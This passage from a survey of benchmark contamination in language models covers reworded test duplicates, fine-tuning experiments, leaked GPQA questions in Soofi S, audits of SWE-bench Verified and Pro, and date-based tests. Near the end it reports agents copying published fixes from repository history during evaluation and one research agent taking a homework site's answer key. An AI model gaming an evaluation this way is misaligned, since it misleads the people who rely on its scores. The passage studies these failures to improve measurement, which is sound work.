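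Most of the duplicates went beyond ordinary rewording. When the researchers sorted 2,350 of them by type, 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs were different problems with the same underlying algorithm. For example, one MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as 1 and each 1 as −1, these are the same problem. A programming teacher would consider practice on the second problem to be learning rather than cheating. A duplicate can even contain a wrong answer. The one for an exercise on the volume of a sphere is a short C function that gives the wrong volume because C rounds 4/3 down to 1.

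A narrower definition yields few additional matches. In *SoftMatcha 2*, Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens of web text for questions from seven benchmarks. They cut each question into overlapping strings of ten tokens and flagged it if at least 80% of the strings had a match. Exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 questions (13.2%). Allowing similar words and added or missing words flagged 36 more, and the researchers confirmed 29 of these by hand.

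In 11 of those 29 cases, the texts differed mainly in their numbers. In one problem from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, two numbers have a sum of 25 and a difference of 11, and the task is to find the larger one. The web text has a sum of 139 and a difference of 19, followed by the solution. But this search compares texts word by word, so it would miss pairs like the two flattening programs.

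### Why standard filters miss them

Developers usually remove test questions from training data by looking for shared text. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several such filters and applied them to the duplicates they had found.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
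|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 characters) | 6.5% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13 words) | 6.1% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested filters together | 10.9% | 0.57% |

The filters may work better on raw data than these rates suggest, because the Allen Institute had already filtered Olmo 3's data and probably removed some of the duplicates that are easiest to catch. Still, the filters clearly leave most reworded questions in place. The researchers surveyed nine model releases and found filtering by meaning mentioned only in Gemini 2.5's, without details.

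Exact copies can also get through. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning dataset contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles. The Allen Institute has since corrected this. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. That is plausible but hard to establish from the scores alone, because the previous training stage raised the score from 18% to 28.4% and the researchers found no copies in its data.

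### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how duplicates affect a score by splitting a benchmark in half and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, the "seen" questions. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions that the model trained on.

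They did this for MBPP, ZebraLogic and the murder mysteries in MuSR. Each mystery is a long story built from a tree of facts about two suspects, and the solver has to name the murderer. To reword a mystery, the researchers generated a new story from the same tree, in some versions after changing branches that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic they reworded the clues, reordered them or changed their theme, and for MBPP they had a model paraphrase the tasks and write alternative programs. The controls were TrueDetective (more detective stories), ARC-Challenge (school science) and HumanEval (more Python exercises). The table gives one reworded version for each benchmark.

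| Benchmark | Duplicates | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR | New story, same tree | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
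| MBPP | Reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both the mysteries it had trained on and those it had not. Accuracy on TrueDetective stayed the same. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern *shallow generalization*, meaning that the gain extends to other questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

The model gained equally on both halves, so it had learned something about this type of mystery rather than simply recalling answers. Part of what it learned was probably Claude's way of reasoning. Claude solves 91.6% of the mysteries. When the solutions used for fine-tuning came from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84%, the fine-tuned model reached only 81% to 83%.

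As a check, they also fine-tuned the model on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to MuSR, and this hardly changed its accuracy. But the texts were not very similar, because Olmo 3's data contain nothing like these mysteries. The experiment did not include newly invented mysteries, which might have helped as much as the duplicates did.

The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised accuracy, and combining all three kinds of change lowered it by more than 8 points on both halves. Many of the "unseen" puzzles were also already in Olmo 3's training data. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised accuracy on HumanEval by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP, so that gain was not shallow. The 7-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is uncertain, because the standard error of the difference is nearly 5 points if we treat the two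 scores as independent.

The evidence that the MuSR gain was shallow is also weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, the control task, where guessing gives about 24%. A model that can hardly do the task might not score higher on it even if its general reasoning had improved.

If shallow generalization is common, a twin test won't detect it. New questions in the style of the old ones resemble the unseen half of the benchmark, so the model's accuracy on them rises too. Whether this counts as inflation depends on what the tester wants to know. A score of 87% is a fair estimate of how well the fine-tuned model solves further MuSR mysteries, but may be a poor guide to how well it weighs evidence in a real investigation.

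### A smaller dose

In those experiments the model trained only on duplicates. To estimate a more realistic rate, the researchers used the search results for MBPP. The judge had marked about 40% of the most similar 0.1% of texts as duplicates, which implies that about 4 in 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001) duplicate any given MBPP problem.

They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. They trained three base models on this mixture for ten passes, and on a clean set for comparison.

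| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | With reworded mysteries | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Training on reworded mysteries raised accuracy on the unseen half by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The result for Olmo 3 is the least certain. After five passes, its two versions did equally well on unseen mysteries, and about half of the later gap came from the version with clean data getting worse. That version ended at 51%, compared with 50% for guessing between two suspects.

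Calling the amount of duplicate data "realistic" is also generous. Olmo 3's data contain no duplicates of MuSR, and the rate comes from elementary programming exercises, which are probably among the most repeated tasks on the web. The models saw each duplicate ten times.

The table shows why reworded questions are hard to detect from a model's answers. After training on exact copies, Qwen3 was 34 points more accurate on the seen half than on the unseen half. After training on reworded mysteries, the difference was only 5 points, although accuracy had risen by at least 10 points on both halves. Comparing the two halves would therefore reveal the exact copies but miss most of the effect of the reworded ones.

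### Copies of a test in pretraining

Pretraining uses far more text than fine-tuning, so a test question makes up a much smaller share of the data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the scores. At around 100 copies, accuracy rose steeply to near its maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of all training tokens.

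When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell back to practically zero, regardless of the number of copies. The large difference in ability between the models could explain why this seems to contradict the MuSR result. A model with 344 million parameters and little training can't solve competition problems, so it can only benefit by reciting. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could already solve some mysteries and had worked solutions to learn from.

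Even one copy left a trace in the token probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues measured each model's loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct solutions, and fitted a curve for each number of copies R:

loss = E(R) + C₀(R) × C^(−α(R))

C is the amount of computation used in training, C₀ and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. With no copies, E was 3.594, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 36 equally likely tokens (e^3.594 ≈ 36). With 316 copies, E was 0.035, which is almost no uncertainty.

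Nearly all models trained with a single copy of the test had a loss below 3.594, the limit estimated for unlimited computation on clean data. That limit was extrapolated from five very small models, so it is a poor guide to what large ones can achieve. But exposure to the test clearly affects the loss well before it affects the score.

Randomness in text generation also disrupted recitation. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most probable token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models trained on few copies, but divided those of heavily contaminated models by up to 40. To recite a solution, a model has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of doing so at each token, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. A tester could look for this pattern without seeing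 the training data, though a large model that can work out a solution may recover from a wrong token where these small ones could not.

### Whether models forget test questions

A model that sees a test question early in training may have forgotten it by the end. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) found that further training on new data reduces the effect of contamination, including in a 7-billion-parameter model. Part of the reason is weight decay, a standard procedure that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − d, then after T steps an early adjustment retains only (1 − d)^T of its original size. The paper uses this formula to bound how long forgetting takes.

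Schaeffer and colleagues saw similar dilution when they trained their models on up to 16 times as much data. The extra data lowered the loss on MATH when the training set contained few copies of the test, but raised it when there were many, because the copies then made up a smaller share of the data. Similarly, fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems helped models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test but raised the loss of those trained on more, apparently because they forgot memorized solutions faster than they learned to solve problems.

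*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the 2024 experiment and also found substantial forgetting. A statistically significant effect remained for questions the model had seen 144 times, even after much more training. The researchers suspect these questions were easier than the comparison questions.

Forgetting is less reassuring when material recurs throughout training. The 2024 study found the strongest overfitting on such examples, stronger even than on examples seen near the end of training. Common programming tasks probably recur this way, in many different wordings. Some recent models still remember test questions. ERNIE recited most of GSM8k, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a base model reciting four coding problems in their original order, including the misspelling "examble".

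### Reworded GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, and published most of its training data. Outsiders soon found that the data included reworded questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, both in English and in German translation. The hardest part of GPQA, called GPQA-Diamond, is commonly used to measure leading models. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) confirmed the finding in a revised version of their report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, and explained how the questions got into the data.

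The consortium had deliberately trained the model on paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks. Many benchmarks come in two parts, one for training and one for testing, and a program selected the parts labelled "train". GPQA has only test questions, but the site that hosts it labels them "train" by default, so the program selected them too. The same thing happened with three other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, on which the consortium had not reported scores. Together, the paraphrased questions made up only about 0.05% of the data for the second phase of training.

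Nobody noticed the reworded questions during training. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% over that phase, with no jump when they appeared. Scores on other benchmarks also rose, by 9 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and by 18 on HumanEval.

Comparing Soofi S with a similar model would have been more revealing. Soofi S has the same architecture as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and originally scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The two models were nearly level on related tests, with Soofi S 1.1 points ahead on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 0.2 points behind on MMLU-Pro. This suggests that much of the GPQA-Diamond lead came from the reworded questions, although the test has only 198 questions, so the standard error of the lead is about 5 points.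 Training a version of the model without the reworded questions would have settled this, but the consortium did not do so.

Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages for all the models they had compared. Their program now checks each dataset against a list of the parts actually meant for training, which should prevent this mistake. They also screen the final training data for runs of words that also appear in their test questions. That screen would probably not have caught the GPQA questions, because the consortium had paraphrased them.

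## SWE-bench Verified: coding tasks whose solutions were public

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of repairs to real software. Every answer was on a public website before the benchmark existed, so developers could train on the answers without a labelling mistake like the one that put GPQA questions into Soofi S's training data.

### How a published fix becomes a test

Much open-source software is on GitHub, where anyone can read a project's code and its complete history, together called a repository. Users report bugs there as "issues". A programmer with a fix submits the proposed changes as a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they approve.

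*SWE-bench* (2023) turned 2,294 of these fixes, from 12 popular Python projects, into test tasks. The model gets the text of the issue and the repository from before the fix, and has to change the code. A program runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set failed before the human fix and passed after it. The second passed both before and after, and shows whether the model's change breaks anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model.

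Epoch AI, a research group, explains that the benchmark's creators kept a pull request only if the maintainers had merged it and it changed the project's tests. The merged fix shows that the task can be solved, and the tests let a program grade other solutions. Both come from public data that AI developers collect for training. Popular projects also have release notes and discussions of the change, so a model may have been trained on the same fix in several forms.

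### Probing models for the fixes

By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated why, and in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) it recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models after GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task involves Django, a framework for building websites. The task's tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI attributes this knowledge to Django's release notes. A developer who had removed every copy of the benchmark from the training data would still have kept those notes, because people who build websites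 want a model to know them.

To look for recall more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each of the 500 tasks. It gave GPT-5 the description, fix and tests for each task, and 15 turns to try different prompts and build on earlier replies. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. GPT-5's questions could have given away the answer, so a second judge checked every case of strong contamination for excessive hints, and the auditors read the examples they published.

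All three models reproduced a fix or the text of a task in some cases. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced the substance of the bug report and the corrected line of code. GPT-5.2 was given a hint about a missing username and proposed a check for a missing username or password, exactly as in the real fix. The published example for Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. The model quoted several lines of Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word, but the fix deleted those lines, so any model taking the test could have read them in the repository.

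OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, and it describes no control with tasks too new for the models to have seen. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) do give rates in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its replies contained details it had not yet received. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of tasks, but naming the right file was enough to count, and someone who knows Django well could often guess it. On more than 18%, the models recalled specific code or tests. This experiment also lacked a control with new tasks.

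### Flawed tests and remembered details

OpenAI's audit also found flawed tasks, which lower scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The auditors judged 82 of these tasks (59.4%) to have serious flaws in the tests or the description.

In 49 tasks the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. For one task in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 26 tasks the tests check for behaviour that the description omits. One pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. The remaining seven tasks have other faults. The auditors looked only at tasks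 that o3 had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of it.

Memory raises scores, and it helps most on these flawed tasks. A model that has stored the pylint fix will call the function `get_annotation` and pass, while a better programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail. Roughly,

score = solved correctly − wrongly rejected + passed only through memory

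Suppose one model can solve 400 of the 500 tasks without memorized solutions, the tests reject 60 of those solutions, and memory lets the model pass 50 tasks it would otherwise have failed. Another model also solves 400, loses 20 to bad tests and gains 10 from memory. Both score 78%. Inflation, the score minus accuracy on equally flawed new tasks, is 10 percentage points for the first model and 2 for the second. Both scores are slightly below the 80% of tasks the models can solve without memory, so a score can understate a model's ability even when memory has inflated it substantially.

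The 31 nearly impossible tasks give a partial estimate of how much memorization raised GPT-5.2's score. If the model passed all 31 only because it had memorized the missing details, those tasks added 6.2 points. The real effect could be smaller, because the model may have guessed some of the details, since programmers often choose similar names. It could also be larger, because memorization may have helped with ordinary tasks too.

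Some bug reports contain the solution. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found in 2024 that for 32.67% of successful solutions, the issue text or the comments below it gave the fix. A model can pass such a task with little skill, even if it did not see the solution in training. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that a newly collected task can still have weak tests, and that a model may have seen the solution to a well-tested task in training. These two problems therefore have to be fixed separately.

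### New issues and renamed code

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, without the code, and asked which file contained the bug. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the Verified tasks. The researchers then repeated the test with 217 mostly newer issues from the same projects and 245 issues from seven other popular projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch. In their chart, the ten models average 67% on Verified and 50% on each of the other two sets.

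Memory may not explain all of this gap, because reviewers had removed vague issues from Verified, and a clear issue makes the file easier to guess. But the models averaged about 64% on 200 tasks from the original SWE-bench that are outside Verified, so the screening probably explains only a few points. The gap also remained when the researchers left out issues that mention a file path.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorized particular tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects. Their chart supports memorization better than bias, since the models did no better on newer issues from the 12 projects than on issues from other projects. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) gives some evidence of bias. On its newer issues, the best agent solved 22.96% of tasks from SWE-bench's projects and 18.89% of tasks from others, even though the other projects were generally simpler.

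The 17-point gap in naming files doesn't measure how much scores are inflated, because during the real test a model can search the repository and find the file without remembering it. Recall can also help a model without producing copied code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that also uses merged pull requests, compared agents' successful solutions with the published ones and found too little similarity for word-for-word recall. But a model that remembers only which file to open, or what to call a parameter, would also pass that check.

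Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on scores by disguising the repositories without changing how the code behaved. A program replaced each project's own names for files, functions and classes with plausible alternatives, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The researchers also reordered the definitions within files, rewrote the code around the bug and reworded the issue. They ran the projects' tests to confirm that the reordered and rewritten code still worked and still contained the bug.

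| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | All changes | Total drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | | | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Rewording the issue made almost no difference, while replacing the names lowered each model's score by 6 to 7 points. Gemini had the largest total drop, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

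Unfamiliar names could make a repository harder for anyone, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks from after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This is a weak control because there were so few successes to lose. On Verified, the disguise reduced the model's successes by about a quarter. A proportional loss on the new tasks would be only four or five, which chance variation between runs could hide. The number of steps the model took is more informative. The disguise increased it by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, which suggests that the model had been using familiar names to navigate the older repositories.

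A drop of 6 to 14 points is the best available estimate of inflation on Verified, but it combines general knowledge of the projects with knowledge of the particular fixes. Someone who wants a model to repair Django will benefit from its general knowledge of Django, so only the part of the drop that comes from knowing the fixes is misleading. For a company with private code, the whole drop is misleading. The estimate may also be too low, because a model that remembers the logic of a fix can apply it under other names. In one Django task, the disguise raised the number of steps from 37 to 217, but the model still submitted the same fix.

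### SWE-Bench Pro

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended that developers report scores on SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI built this harder benchmark of 1,865 tasks (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). The 731 public tasks come from 11 open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. The researchers expected companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. Another 276 tasks come from private code that Scale AI bought from startups. The company kept back the other 858 tasks, from 12 different open-source projects, to test for overfitting later.

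When OpenAI probed models for contamination, it found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model recited a complete fix. This is encouraging, but Pro's fixes are also much harder to recite. According to Deng and colleagues, they average 107 lines across four files, while 161 of the 500 in Verified change only one or two lines.

Scale AI's announcement *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 23.1% and 14.9%. The standard error of each difference is nearly 3 points, so the drop for GPT-5 is unlikely to be chance, but the drop for Claude could be. Scale AI presents the result as evidence that models generalize poorly to unseen code, but it also argues that models have probably not trained on the public tasks' copyleft code. If so, memorized solutions cannot explain the gap. The private repositories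 may be harder, since success rates on individual repositories ranged from below 10% to above 50%. Comparing the public tasks with the 858 held-back tasks would be more informative, because both sets come from the same kind of source.

Deng and colleagues later reported a far larger gap for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the private ones. The two scores may come from runs with different settings, which can change scores a great deal on this benchmark. For example, GPT-5 scored about 23% on the public tasks at launch but 36.3% on a later leaderboard, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, which set no limit on cost and allowed 250 turns.

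The best score on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Some of this rise may come from more generous settings, but models also improved rapidly over the period. OpenAI then audited Pro as well. A program flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and two groups reviewed the flagged tasks separately. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on July 8, 2026.

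Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so incomplete solutions pass. The agents judged this the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The other broken tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark, have tests that are too strict or instructions that are incomplete or misleading. If nobody could pass those tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 75% to 77%, yet the best model reached 80.3%. It must therefore have passed at least 4% to 5% of the tasks despite such faults. It may have guessed what the tests required, remembered the fix or found it during the evaluation, and the score does not show which.

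By then AI companies had acknowledged some memorization in Pro. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included a footnote about evidence of it. In a footnote for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic stated that its screening had flagged some problems and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without them. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* objects that Anthropic published neither the list of problems nor the score without them. The lead also doesn't rule out inflation, since memorization could have raised both models' scores. Outsiders can't easily repeat these analyses. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI has not published its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark, so nobody else can recalculate a score on the tasks OpenAI judged sound.

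### Finding the answer during the test

A coding agent can also find the published fix while it works if the repository it receives includes later project history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from that history. Testers can prevent this by blocking network access and deleting all project history from after the issue, as Epoch AI did for the runs in its *SWE-bench Verified*. These precautions don't stop a model from using fixes it memorized during training.

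Blocking access is harder when the test is meant to measure research on the web. In one of Wang and colleagues' medical examples, Tongyi DeepResearch opened a page on Chegg, a homework site, that contained the answer to the question. It then abandoned its own reasoning and gave that answer. Switching off search would prevent such cases but would also prevent legitimate research. On MedMCQA, the agent scored 72.5% without search and 87.3% with it. That gain combines what it learned from medical sources with what it copied from answer keys. Wang and colleagues recommend that testers block the agent from benchmark pages and publish its searches, so that others can see where an answer came from.

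### Tasks without a public fix

Newer coding benchmarks avoid published solutions by having people write the tasks. DeepSWE, which replaced Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, has 113 original tasks whose solutions no project ever merged, with tests written by hand. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, after checking them for near-copies in 93 public datasets. Such tasks take more work to create, because people have to write the fix and tests that SWE-bench's creators could collect from GitHub. If the tasks use well-known repositories, a model may still benefit from knowing the code around the bug, as the experiment with replaced names suggests.

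## Questions dated before and after a model's training cutoff

Sorting existing questions by date takes less work than writing new tasks by hand. Developers stop collecting material for a model's main training at a date called the *training cutoff*. The model may have seen questions from before that date but should not have seen later ones. If it is less accurate on the later questions, it may have remembered answers to the earlier ones. As with a twin test, though, a model that had seen none of the questions might show part of the same drop.

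This date test doesn't require anyone to write a matching set of questions, but as a result the older and newer questions aren't matched. The newer ones may be harder or concern subjects the model knows less about.

### Programming contests in 2023 and 2024

The first evidence came from contest websites, which publish dated problems throughout the year, and it concerns models that are now several generations old. In March 2023, Horace He reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten very easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, one such site, but none of ten recent ones.

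Huang, Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison with nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023). GPT-4, whose training cutoff was September 2021, solved 81.42% of the easy problems published up to then and 11.73% of the later ones. Its success rate fell from 43.72% to zero on medium problems and from 11.41% to zero on hard ones. Codeforces rates problems by how contestants perform on them, so an easy problem from 2022 should have been about as hard for people as an easy one from 2019.

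Comparing two models on the same problems gives better evidence. GPT-4 has a September 2021 cutoff, and GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, has an April 2023 cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse than GPT-4 on easy problems from before September 2021 but better on easy problems from between the two cutoffs. A change in difficulty can't easily explain this reversal.

Some of GPT-4's fall may still have come from the newer problems being harder. Huang and colleagues treat only problems from after March 2023 as new to DeepSeek-Coder, but its success rate on easy problems also fell after September 2021, from 22.67% to 12.50%. GPT-4's fell from 73.19% to 11.53%. If harder problems had reduced GPT-4's success rate in the same proportion as DeepSeek-Coder's, it would still have solved about 40% of the newer ones. Harder problems would therefore leave nearly half of its fall unexplained.

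In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 did better on Codeforces problems that public GitHub repositories mentioned more often. For problems from before the cutoff, each unit increase in the log of the number of mentions raised the odds of passing a test case by 4.5%, after adjustment for difficulty. For later problems, the number of mentions made no difference. If well-known problems were simply easier, the relation should have continued after the cutoff. But the effect is small. If the log is natural, a hundredfold increase in mentions raises the odds by only about 22%.

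*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies the date test with a benchmark that adds problems from new coding contests. It scores a model on problems published after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer gives no cutoff. Its 511 problems, collected over about a year, come from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. On LeetCode problems, a DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of those from May 2023 but about 0% of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o also did worse on problems from after its cutoff in late 2023.

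GPT-4 Turbo's training cutoff came before any of these problems were published. Its accuracy did not change drastically from month to month, so the LeetCode problems had probably not become much harder. Models' accuracy on AtCoder problems was also fairly stable, perhaps because fewer AtCoder solutions had reached the training data.

Later models soon improved on the near-zero scores on new problems. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on Codeforces contests that all took place after the cutoff for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. GPT-4o reached a rating of 808, better than 11% of contestants, and o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, reached 1258, better than 62%.

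### Theorems from research papers

Research papers have dates too. For *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that turns theorems into questions. In one run it took 4,000 mathematics papers from arXiv, a public repository, and found 14,747 theorems. Only 407 had a single exact answer, and 280 usable questions remained after the program removed trivial ones. One question is how many triangles there are in a Peisert graph, a type of network, with q points. The answer is q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48.

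GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on papers from 2025, after their cutoffs, than on papers from 2022. The researchers suggest that the training data contained a lot of mathematics from shortly before the cutoff, which made the models more familiar with current topics. They doubt that mathematics had become easier.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, adapted this method for a larger study. They produced 1,643 questions from 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, leaving out questions whose solutions took fewer than six steps. They tested eight models, two each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Accuracy rose after the cutoffs by an average of 2.19 points, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

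The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the same kind of source, using the paper's own text. Accuracy on these did fall after the cutoff, by about 3.5 to 5.3 points in one set and 0.7 to 2.3 points in another. So whether the date test shows a drop can depend on how researchers turn a paper into questions.

A 2025 draft of *Beyond Memorization* presented the stable accuracy as a sign that multi-step questions resist contamination. The final version warns that a model may have seen the material even if its accuracy does not fall.

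### Rewording questions that had shown a fall

To check whether this was limited to research papers, Zhang, Dev and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same program would still solve each one. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the new versions and no longer found a clear drop in performance after the cutoff. The GPT-4o result is more informative because the original GPT-4's cutoff came before all 400 problems. The researchers present these results as a chart, which makes it hard to judge how much of the change could be due to chance.

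They also wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events. o4-mini reworded each question but left the options and the correct answer unchanged.

| Model | Change after cutoff, original wording | Change after cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.65 points | −0.62 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.04 points | +2.81 points |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.59 points | −4.99 points |

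Rewording turned the fall into a rise for GPT-4 and made it smaller for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, though GPT-4o mini still lost 5 points.

News questions are also an odd test of contamination. A model should do worse on events missing from its training data, so a lower score on them doesn't show that its earlier answers were illegitimate. The drops in score were small, so the models could probably guess many answers from the options. Rewording may have made answers to the older questions harder to recall, or answers to the newer ones easier to guess.

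### Tracing an answer to training documents

Zhang, Dev and colleagues used *influence functions* to look for a cause inside a model. An influence function estimates how much more probable an answer would become if one document had counted slightly more in training. Retraining the model for each document would be far too expensive, so the method approximates the result with calculus. It works out which small changes to the parameters would make the answer more probable, and how extra weight on the document would change the parameters. If the two sets of changes point in the same direction, the document gets a high score:

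influence = −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L

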